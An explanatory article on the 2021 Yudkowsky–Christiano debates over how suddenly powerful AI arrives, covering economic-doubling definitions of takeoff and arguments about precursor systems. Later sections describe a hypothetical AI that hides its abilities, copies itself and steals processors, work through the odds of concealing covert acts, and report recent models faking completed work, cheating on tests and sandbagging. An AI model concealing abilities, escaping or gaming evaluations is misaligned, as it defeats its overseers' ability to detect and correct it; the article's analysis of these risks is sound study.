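# The 2021 Yudkowsky–Christiano debates on how suddenly powerful AI will arrive

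## Who was arguing, and about what

The Yudkowsky–Christiano debates were a series of written conversations, held in online chat rooms from September to November 2021, about how abruptly artificial intelligence would transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had both spent years working on the dangers of advanced AI, and both thought that machines would eventually far exceed human abilities and that this could end in catastrophe. They disagreed about what would happen beforehand. Christiano expected AI to remake the economy, visibly and at great profit, for some years before any system could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky thought the economy could look much as it always had until very shortly before the catastrophe.

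Much practical planning depends on this. If the build-up is gradual, people will see powerful AI coming and can practise on systems a little below human level. If it is sudden, whoever builds the decisive system will need safety methods that nobody has been able to test. Scott Alexander drew this contrast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still the most readable outside account of the dispute.

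### The participants

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. MIRI reports in its index of the conversations that by the autumn of 2021 the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, as he saw almost no progress on alignment and had no promising ideas of his own left. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI and was setting up the Alignment Research Center, also a non-profit, that year.

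Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman also did a good part of the arguing. Cotra was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had devised the "biological anchors" method of forecasting AI, which estimates how much computation a transformative system would need by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. Yudkowsky wrote a fictional dialogue arguing against that method in October, between chat sessions. Shulman was a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He published little for a wide audience, but people who worry about AI thought highly of him. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later introduced him by saying that perhaps three people in the world had thought as rigorously about so many topics. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had been debating Yudkowsky separately, started the debates by asking Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay on the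 subject.

### Takeoff and foom

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to far exceeding human abilities. The usual reason for expecting one is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI system, followed by assistants that do 2%, then 5%, then 50%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can, would do all of the work, faster than people, and would cost far less to copy. In this illustration, takeoff happens once the loop starts to speed up AI progress noticeably.

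In recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems carry out the next round. Yudkowsky calls a very rapid rise in AI capability by this route "foom", and he also uses the word as a verb.

Christiano's view is called slow takeoff, or soft takeoff. He made it testable by predicting that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Fast takeoff, or hard takeoff, is the view that decisive AI capability will arrive without any such build-up. People who hold Christiano's view are often called gradualists, because they expect important technologies to improve in many small steps in ability and effect. A discontinuity is a jump far above the past trend.

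"Slow" is a misleading word here, because readers take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, urges people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard", but the older terms have stuck.

### From 2008 to 2021

Yudkowsky had already debated this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson thought an AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people would invent many things over decades or longer, each invention making others possible, with no single moment when the revolution happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had something like a human-level AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anything from a few hours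 to a few years. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, a prediction that Astral Codex Ten says has held up badly because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano took Hanson's gradualist side but did not adopt his prediction about uploads.

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning at length in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). By Alexander's account, the paper goes through the usual historical analogies and finds that they support contradictory conclusions, so one has to ask how the process itself would work. One of its thought experiments starts from the fact that human engineers had been doubling the density of transistors on computer chips about every year and a half. If the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, a year of thinking would take them thirty-one seconds, and the next doubling would take under a minute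 if thinking were the only input. In practice, factories and experiments would soon limit the pace. But the example shows that a steady historical trend may depend on the speed and quality of the minds doing the research, which AI would change.

Christiano published his essay "Takeoff speeds" on his blog in February 2018. It replies briefly to each argument for fast takeoff that he had come across, including the leap from chimpanzees to humans and recursive self-improvement. He wrote it partly to prompt a statement of the opposing case that he could understand. For a long time, MIRI's staff gave him only brief comments, explaining that other work came first and that their silence did not mean they agreed. The full reply came three and a half years after the essay.

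By then the two sides disagreed about how the intervening years had gone. In the log of their first debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano opened by saying that forecasts for 2015–2020 based on Yudkowsky's views would have been "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky answered that events had turned out further from Hanson's views than he had expected. He counted this as his own mistake, though not one that supported gradualism.

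### The recorded sessions

The exchanges about takeoff come in the middle of a longer series, which MIRI collected as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". The rest of the series is mostly about how hard alignment is.

| Dates in 2021 | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Yudkowsky's rebuttal of "Takeoff speeds", then the first live debate |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each view predicts; styles of forecasting; computing power versus new designs, in AI and in brains |
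| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; how AI improves with scale; its economic effects |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky, with comments from Ngo, Shulman and MIRI's Rob Bensinger | Why early prototypes should have little impact; concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | A larger group | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology; gradualism |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky, with comments from Ngo, Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky | EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play; near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |

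Bensinger edited and posted the logs (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). They appeared on MIRI's blog and on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss AI risk. The first debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) went up on 22 November and the session with Cotra (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021) went up three days later, so the last conversation was still going when the first became public.

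MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Yudkowsky wrote his rebuttal live, going through Christiano's essay heading by heading, pasting in passages and typing his reactions from 16:52 to 21:31. Christiano joined at 22:15, and they continued until after midnight. Much of what either man said that night, including the figures, was a guess made in passing.

Both men also became frustrated. Near the end of the rebuttal, Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't written it as calmly as such arguments should be written, and said that he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. About an hour later, Christiano told him that he couldn't work out whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand him, wasn't trying to, or was just being annoying for effect. Some of the incomprehension was real. Yudkowsky doubted that he could briefly translate Christiano's phrase "is roughly as fast as the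 humans" into his own way of thinking, and Christiano called Yudkowsky's models of how the decisive system would arise "bonkers". Their search for something to bet on went so badly partly because they had trouble translating between their views.

### What each of them believed

In the first session, Christiano argued that AI systems would become more useful in each field by small steps until their output matched that of the humans working there, which he called the crossover point. The length of takeoff after that would depend on how quickly AI could double its own impact. He expected a doubling to take something like a year, while Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to require weeks or less. He expected AI research to accelerate gradually too. At some point AI tools would make the whole field move twice as fast; the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. By then AI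 would be an industry with trillions of dollars invested in it, and its leading firms would already have made the easy improvements, so a newcomer with one neglected idea could not overtake them all. Earlier systems would have been able to do practically everything the most dangerous system could do, only less well or more slowly.

Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that neither its date nor the path to it was predictable. He thought there was a core of generality to be found, a mechanism that would work across very many domains once it worked at all. His main evidence was human evolution, in which natural selection shaped brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear reactors. He thought the first AI with such a core might well be an odd prototype from outside the main industry. It would improve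 rapidly with more computing power or by redesigning itself, and it would kill everyone unless its makers had solved alignment. He pictured the economy growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead", with little sign of earlier AI in the statistics because regulators and bureaucracies would keep most of it out of use.

In MIRI's own summary of the disagreement, Christiano's view is that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was already essentially AGI technology, and that people needed only to scale it up steadily "over the coming decades". That may be a fair account of how he saw the long lead-up to powerful AI, but it leaves out the final stretch, when he expected the pace of research to double in months. The summary therefore makes his forecast seem much less dramatic than it is in the logs.

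Christiano wrote in his essay that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, with the world changing so fast that people could easily fail to respond in time. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten, and in a separate comment he gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky had in mind. He said he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused for some reason to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, because the unused capacity would be put to use all at once.

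Yudkowsky wrote that he could "guarantee" that people looking back on a fast takeoff would be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it, and he was happy to count GPT-3 as one of them. His examples from other fields also had precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that very nearly did, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before the aeroplane that flew. But earlier nuclear experiments produced little net power, and the Wrights' prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He rejected the inference that a system containing 95% of the technology must have had at least a tenth of the effect on the world. He was also willing to discuss a future in which AGI arrived by many small steps at the centre of a crowded industry, as Christiano expected, though he thought it unlikely and believed that everyone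 would die in that future too.

Pressed on the same point, Christiano said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that he had no strong view on whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology. His claim was about what those systems could do. If some system could foom in a day, then a system years before it could have foomed in a month, and the earlier system would have done so first.

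## Defining slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by the growth of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. In "Takeoff speeds" he predicted that output will double over "a complete 4 year interval" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, he predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. A takeoff counts as fast if the shorter doubling happens before the longer one is complete.

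An economy that doubles every n years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Astral Codex Ten gives the current doubling time as about 25 years. In his first debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put world growth at 3–4% a year, which would double the economy every 18 to 23 years. So even a slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow for four years at about five times its 2021 rate. The eight-year doubling requires about 9% a year, a little less than the 10% in a single year that Christiano proposed as a bet in the same debate.

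### A path that passes and a path that fails

Here are two invented economies. Both start at 100, after a long spell of 3% growth.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 5% | 109 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 7% | 117 |
| 4 | 25% | 166 | 12% | 131 |
| 5 | 35% | 224 | 25% | 164 |
| 6 | 60% | 359 | 110% | 344 |
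| 7 | 100% | 717 | | |

Path A is a slow takeoff. Output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, from 105 to 224, and the first one-year doubling doesn't start until year 7. Path B is a fast takeoff, because output doubles within year 6 after rising by only 57% over the previous four years. But output in path B also grows by 12% in one year and 25% in the next before it doubles, so a takeoff can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and still give some economic warning.

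The wording doesn't specify whether the two intervals may overlap. I scored the two paths on the natural reading, which is that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the four-year doubling only had to finish first, almost any path would pass, including Path B. An economy that doubled in the past year, and was also growing in the three years before that, has more than doubled over the past four years, so its four-year doubling must have finished slightly before the one-year doubling.

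On the strict reading, path A passes the four-year version of Christiano's test but fails the eight-year version. The first two-year doubling in path A covers years 5 and 6, and output rises by only 87% over the eight years before that.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts applied the strict reading to estimates of output going back to prehistory and found two exceptions to the slow pattern. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. All growth since then, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow. Figures for such remote periods are little better than guesses, and AI Impacts calls the records for the older case sparse.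 Still, a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for five thousand years. The most likely precedent for such a break is the arrival of agriculture, the sort of event that people compare with AI.

Forecasters have faced the same ambiguities. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, the four-year test stood at 57% in the autumn of 2025. The eight-year version, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61%, although its wording seems to allow overlap, which should make a "yes" nearly certain if growth ever gets that high. Many forecasters probably doubt that it will. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asked whether any such interval would come before 2050, and users gave it 43%. These forecasts combine doubts about explosive growth with opinions about its shape, so they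 are poor evidence on whether takeoff would be slow or fast.

### When steady AI progress fails the test

AI can improve steadily and still produce a fast takeoff by this definition. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects the size of the whole economy until just before it makes up most of it.

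A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano since its writer treats the test as his own, works out how fast AI output can grow before takeoff no longer counts as slow. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to nothing and the total was about 1, so the economy had already just about doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall.

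The same calculation works for other growth rates. If AI output multiplies by k each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1/(k − 2) of human output. At k = 4 that is one half, so the total has grown by only about 50% beforehand, and ordinary human growth isn't enough to supply the rest of a doubling. At k = 10 it is one eighth. Whether takeoff counts as slow therefore depends on whether AI output more or less than triples each year, and the guess in the reply is that it was then growing faster than that.

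Christiano expected several things to slow takeoff. Humans and AIs would be worth more working together than the sum of their separate contributions, computers and factories would take time to build, and investment in AI could not keep multiplying once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But AI firms might use much of their AI labour to improve AI, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small share of the economy. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but this was a smaller concession to Yudkowsky than it appears, because nearly all of that probability was now on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for more abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

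He also thought that some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they valued AI research against other mental work. Price indexes raise a similar problem. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The basket then costs 55% of what it did before. If those goods become ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about 50%, so a far larger advance in technology makes little difference to measured output.

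### Whether a slower takeoff means faster progress

Christiano began his essay by claiming that a slower takeoff means faster progress. If weaker AI transforms the world before superintelligence arrives, then at any date before then, the world has changed more than it would have in a fast takeoff. On a graph of AI's impact over time, the "slow" line is above the "fast" line all the way up.

Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He wrote in Yudkowsky and Christiano that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further from the present. Christiano's graph fixes the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable, but that date depends on how intelligence scales, which was one of the things the two disagreed about. In Yudkowsky's version of the graph, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, climbs gradually and peaks later.

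Some made-up dates show how both graphs can be right. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 either way, a slow takeoff might have AI remaking whole industries from 2030, while a fast one would show little until 2035, so the slow world changes sooner. But someone who came to believe that a single discovery would be enough for superintelligence might also expect it earlier, in 2030, while a gradualist who saw many steps remaining still expected it in 2040. On those dates, the fast world has been transformed or destroyed by 2031, when AI is only starting to affect the slow one.

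Christiano's graph is useful for asking how much warning people would get before a given date. For the reason Yudkowsky gave, it does not show which camp expects the world to change sooner. The same problem limits the complaint that "slow takeoff" is a bad name for something possibly earlier and faster. The slow view implies more change before superintelligence, but it implies an earlier start only if both sides agree on when superintelligence arrives.

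### Yudkowsky's picture and the test

Christiano described fast takeoff as growth accelerating from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. Yudkowsky didn't think this described his view. He pictured an economy that grew at about 5% a year until the end and never reached 3,000%. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AGI building molecular machinery could depart from the trend with nothing to push it back.

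In that world, neither doubling happens while anyone is alive to record it. Yudkowsky would accept the test only if "consuming and transforming the solar system" in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He would then happily argue that no four-year doubling would precede it. Astral Codex Ten similarly imagines GDP as AIs might measure it after wiping out humanity. The test can then classify his view as fast, but it still doesn't describe what he expected.

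Yudkowsky also thought that a slow takeoff needed an unlikely combination of events. Somebody would have to build AI general enough to double the world economy, regulators would have to allow its use, and nobody could build anything general enough to end the world during the four years the doubling took. When he asked whether the forecast changed if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said he would have been wrong if that meant a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy) and not just that things felt crazy.

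The four-year requirement becomes harder to meet as the expected date of the first one-year doubling gets closer. If that doubling begins at the start of 2029, the last four-year interval that could finish before it is 2025 to 2028. If output grows by 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it has to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to double in time. So anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy within two or three years of late 2026 should expect a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, however gradually the technology improves.

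### Measuring takeoff by what AI can do

Later writers have mostly preferred to measure the time between two levels of AI ability. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point at which it could perform 100%, which is Davidson's definition of AGI. Davidson credits Shulman with many of the report's core ideas, and both Christiano and Yudkowsky gave him feedback.

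The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, how quickly its effect on the world increases. Christiano's test measures only impact. Davidson's 20%-to-100% interval measures what AI could do, including work that firms haven't yet given it or that the law forbids it to do. It can therefore describe Yudkowsky's scenario as a very short interval during which output hardly changes. However, it requires somebody to judge what share of the world's mental work an AI "could readily" do, whereas Christiano's test uses output figures that statistical offices publish.

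Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that the interval would last less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten years. He said these numbers were still in flux.

Davidson also applied the same measure to AI research alone, from the point when AI could do 20% of that work to the point when it could do all of it. The chance of a takeoff in under a year then drops from 25% to about 10%. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of the research and speeding up its own improvement. Starting the measurement at 20% of the research removes this head start. This version also tracks the feedback loop directly, and that loop may be well under way while AI is still a small part of world output.

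Christiano had used this kind of measure in the 2021 debate, when he talked about AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it had. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such a thing, and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested either how fast the computing power needed for a given task was falling or how fast the quality of results was rising for a fixed amount of resources. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

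Other definitions measure the time between broader milestones, such as from the first AIs useful enough to transform the world to AIs that exceed humans at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier classified takeoffs by duration alone. According to AI Impacts, a slow takeoff on his scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which he expected to last a few years, would be moderate on that scale. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe only the shape of the curve, so a smooth takeoff could last just a week.

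Some critics of the doubling test object to using economic output at all, because the point that matters for safety is when people can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before growth accelerates, if an AI gained control of key institutions or weapons while most of the economy carried on as usual. It could also come well after, if AI made the world much richer for some years before any system could take control.

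## Does a slightly weaker AI always come first, and does it matter?

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the decisive AI system to have precursors. Christiano also expected the precursors to be transforming the world already, and his essay supports this with a short case that he called the basic argument:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one.
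2. A slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. So the transformation begins before the incredibly intelligent AI exists.

In support of premise 1, Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first.

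An AI can be slightly worse as a piece of technology, because it lacks one of the later system's design ideas or runs on fewer chips, or it can be slightly worse at what it does. Premise 1 is most obviously true of technology, since engineers rarely invent everything in a machine at once, while premise 2 is most plausible for ability. To connect the premises, small differences in design have to make small differences in ability, and those have to make small differences in effect. The slightly worse AI also has to exist for long enough before its successor arrives, because an AI that comes only two days earlier satisfies premise 1 but won't double the world economy in that time.

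### How a small difference could become a large one

Yudkowsky largely agreed with premise 1, but he wrote in Yudkowsky and Christiano that it might be true only in a sense that doesn't matter. In his example, a prototype gives a result so exciting that the company's board decides to spend $100 million on scaling it up. The previous prototype was only slightly worse, but it didn't give that result, so nobody scaled it up.

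Yudkowsky called premise 2 "a massively invalid reasoning step" and gave three objections to it. One is that sharing most of a system's technology doesn't mean sharing most of its ability. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one doesn't necessarily have 95% of the later one's intelligence. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used mostly standard parts, including the same matrix arithmetic as earlier neural networks, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Yudkowsky added that systems with mostly the same technology can also differ greatly in impact, since chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact.

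Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly weaker AI could come first and still have much less effect on the world. He said an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will conceal its abilities and wait, while one that can hide all of it will strike. He also imagined an AI that could design microscopic factories, but not ones good enough to save the world. Its owners would keep quiet about it to avoid unwelcome attention. He gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a milder example. Its first version clearly foreshadowed the second, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods.

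Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that self-improvement can turn a small advantage into an enormous one. He told a story about an AI that DeepMind uses internally to help build smaller AIs. Researchers apply the next generation to itself and get an AI that is substantially better at building AIs. It rebuilds itself, and the excited researchers give it ten times the computing time. The result is general enough to work out that humans exist and that it should hide its abilities from them. It builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals processors, experiments, and becomes superintelligent. The AI at the start of the story already had most of the technology, but it had only helped with a dozen experiments.

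### What the objections establish

The objection about technology defeats premise 2 only for someone who assumes that nearly the same design gives nearly the same power. It doesn't apply to an AI that really is 95% as able as its successor. The objection about concealment does apply to that AI, because its last few percent of ability may decide whether it acts at all. The objection about self-improvement mainly concerns how much time is available. Both premises could be true even if the AI that is mediocre at improving itself comes only a month before the one that is great at it, or, as Yudkowsky also suggested, an hour.

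Yudkowsky claimed only that his story was possible. He complained that people tend to treat any concrete scenario of his as if his whole worldview depended on it, and said he was describing a case nobody had ruled out, in which the precursor had 95% of the code but far less than 95% of the effect. One such case is enough to show that premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. But Christiano's argument is about what will probably happen, so rare counterexamples need not refute it. To forecast a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky had to show that AI was likely to be an exception, and he relied mostly on human evolution to do so.

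The boardroom example is also less convincing now. Since 2021, developers have spent more than $100 million on many successive models, each somewhat better than the last, so they no longer seem to be waiting for one exciting result before spending that much.

Christiano's expectation of smooth progress needs support as well. Yudkowsky objected that the essay treats smoothness as the default, shows that each argument against it might fail, and then returns to the default as though it were established. Someone could equally write an essay that assumed fast takeoff and picked holes in every argument for a slow one. In a separate session, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he suggested a different default, that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships, and that people imagine one smooth curve only when they don't know the details. Human history had a threshold at communication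 or culture, so he guessed that the history of AI will contain some strange thresholds too.

The best support for Christiano's default is the record of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. It puts the base rate of large jumps at "extremely low" and finds none of the arguments for a jump near AGI convincing, though it leaves the question open. This shifts the burden of proof towards Yudkowsky. However, AI Impacts deals separately with measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters when somebody builds the first one, since every such measure has to leave zero at some point. Yudkowsky's core of generality might be such a case. If no existing system has any of it, the rarity of jumps in established trends is weak evidence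 about what will happen when a system first has some.

### The same thing, more slowly

Christiano restates his argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano, saying that earlier systems could do practically whatever the final one does, only more slowly. This version is better than the one in the essay because it is about ability throughout, so it no longer matters how much technology two systems share, and because he says the gap between them will be years. But he assumes that abilities arrive gradually, which is what premise 1 was supposed to make likely.

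Some abilities clearly have slower versions. If a program can do a piece of research in a day, an earlier one plausibly needed a month. It is less clear what a slower version of winning a fight or escaping from a laboratory unnoticed would be, since an AI that is half as good at escaping may fail to escape.

Yudkowsky described the decisive system in three ways, and on any of them a slower version might not exist. It could be the first AI that really improves with more computing power, the first to contain the core of generality, or the first whose self-improvement sustains itself like a nuclear chain reaction. In the last case, earlier systems would improve themselves a little and then stop, rather than foom over a month or a year. Christiano wanted to bet against all three. He thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should be appearing out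 of nowhere too. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent such products, so their absence wouldn't have changed his mind.

### The concealment threshold

If, as claimed, an AI would wait until it could hide everything, AI could improve steadily without anyone seeing steadily worse behaviour. Yudkowsky's 95% referred to how much of the meaning of its acts an AI could hide. The arithmetic is easier if the figure is treated as the chance of getting away with each act, in a plan that needs 50 covert acts and fails if one is discovered.

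| Chance of hiding each act | Chance of hiding all 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

As Yudkowsky said, a modest improvement in concealment turns a hopeless plan into a good one. But the table has a middle row, and the argument doesn't establish how long AI systems would stay there, which depends on how quickly they get better at hiding. Yudkowsky suggested that the 95% system might come only two hours before the complete one, but it could also come several generations of models earlier, and operators might improve their monitoring in the meantime.

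Waiting is also risky for an AI. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, perhaps with a system that has different goals, it may do better to act now, even with a low chance of success, than to wait for an opportunity that only its successor will get. An AI can also misjudge how well it hides. With many systems in use, some would probably act too early and get caught, even if most waited.

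During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators found a good deal of weak deception that people could detect. In tests, models claimed to have done work they hadn't done, cheated on programming tasks, or deliberately scored below their ability when a high score seemed likely to count against them. Some wrote that they intended to mislead in reasoning text that their developers could read. Models also became better at telling when they were being tested. They sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning, and often behaved better when they did.

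Yudkowsky's rebuttal had predicted something like the early part of this. He expected a "little AI" that partly understood its situation and tried to avoid doing things its operators would detect as bad. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with it, or else get scared and try to align it, but fail. The findings fit less well with his claim that an AI that couldn't hide its actions well wouldn't start anything, because many systems that hid theirs very poorly did. But much of this behaviour looks like a habit models picked up from training that rewarded the appearance of success, while Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI with long-term plans, which could gain by waiting.

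Evaluators can also count only the deception they catch, so an AI that successfully waited until it was safe to misbehave would not be counted. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use has part of what it would need to do this, so a clean test result is weaker evidence about that model than about one without the ability. Weak deception did come before any known case of complete concealment, as both men would have expected, but that order is very little evidence of how long the interval between them will be.

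### The essay's list of arguments for fast takeoff

After the basic argument, Christiano's essay goes through nine reasons for expecting a fast takeoff anyway. Yudkowsky responded to each of his answers.

| Argument for fast takeoff | Christiano's answer | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Humans differ little from chimps but achieve far more | Evolution wasn't trying to make chimps useful, but AI developers will be trying to make AI useful | Evolution shows that a small change in design can bring very wide ability |
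| AGI will be a side-effect of other work | People will see AGI coming and invest heavily | He never expected a side-effect |
| AGI is waiting for one key insight, a "secret sauce" | This is historically uncommon | Fission weapons, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 all look like examples |
| AI will cross a threshold of universality | Designers will get universality early, in weak systems | Those systems may still become dangerous quickly |
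| Understanding "clicks" | He didn't yet understand the argument | Brains selected for making handaxes could also build spaceships |
| Early AI will be slow to deploy | Deployment will speed up by degrees as AI improves | The delay is mostly regulation and slow adoption |
| AI will improve itself | An AI that is mediocre at this will come first | Perhaps only a month or an hour earlier |
| One training run can take a system from useless to excellent | Somebody else can train a slightly worse system first | That system is nearly as powerful only if there are no thresholds and no foom |
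| Output will jump when the last human leaves a process | By then humans will be adding only modestly to output | Not very relevant to his view |

Christiano considered whether these arguments might be convincing together even if none was convincing alone. He answered that each is consistent with continuous acceleration, so none undermines it. That doesn't fully address the worry. If nine independent arguments each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 37%, which is close to the one-in-three chance Christiano himself gave to a fast takeoff. These nine overlap a lot, so at 5% each the true figure would be lower.

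### AGI as a side-effect

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected AGI to come as a by-product of work on something else. If it did, nobody would have invested in it beforehand, and a small project could make huge gains very quickly. Yudkowsky thought AGI was rather easier to build on purpose than by accident, but he expected it to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. Heavy investment in AI might therefore go mostly into designs other than the one that mattered.

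In the live debate, Yudkowsky compared the decisive system to an AI that starts working only when somebody tells its makers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano said this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones, though a newcomer with a faster-improving method could still overtake them. He expected people to start using such a method while it was slightly worse than the existing ones, rather than after it had become far better. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

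A reply in the discussion of *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, an AI Alignment Forum post, extends this to methods quite unlike today's language models. Suppose a new method will one day train a superintelligence on a single gaming graphics card. The reply argues that more than a year before that, somebody will have used a less efficient version on a much bigger cluster of computers to automate large parts of AI research. This requires somebody with a big cluster to adopt the method while it is still inefficient, which seems much more likely now than in 2018 because several companies own enormous clusters and are openly trying to build AGI.

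### Universality

A universal AI, as Christiano used the term, could learn on its own and reach any level of ability given enough time, while an AI below that threshold stays limited however long it runs. Christiano doubted that crossing the threshold would bring a sudden change. He thought the argument for one treated early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks to nothing. But designers try to make each system as useful as they can, and if universality is very useful, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. The first universal AIs would then be poor at most things. He even suspected that people could already build one in 2018, and hadn't bothered because it would be too slow to be worth having.

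Yudkowsky found it very plausible that universality would first arrive in a weak system, but takeoff speed depends on how quickly the system improves afterwards. He thought a slow takeoff would require the first universal AI to become useful enough within about a year to double the economy over the next four. That AI would also have to take at least five years to become dangerous, even with a hundred times more computing power. He added that the AI might start with skills no early human had, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and reading its own program. Those skills could speed up its self-improvement, but they would also make it valuable to businesses early on, which supports Christiano's case.

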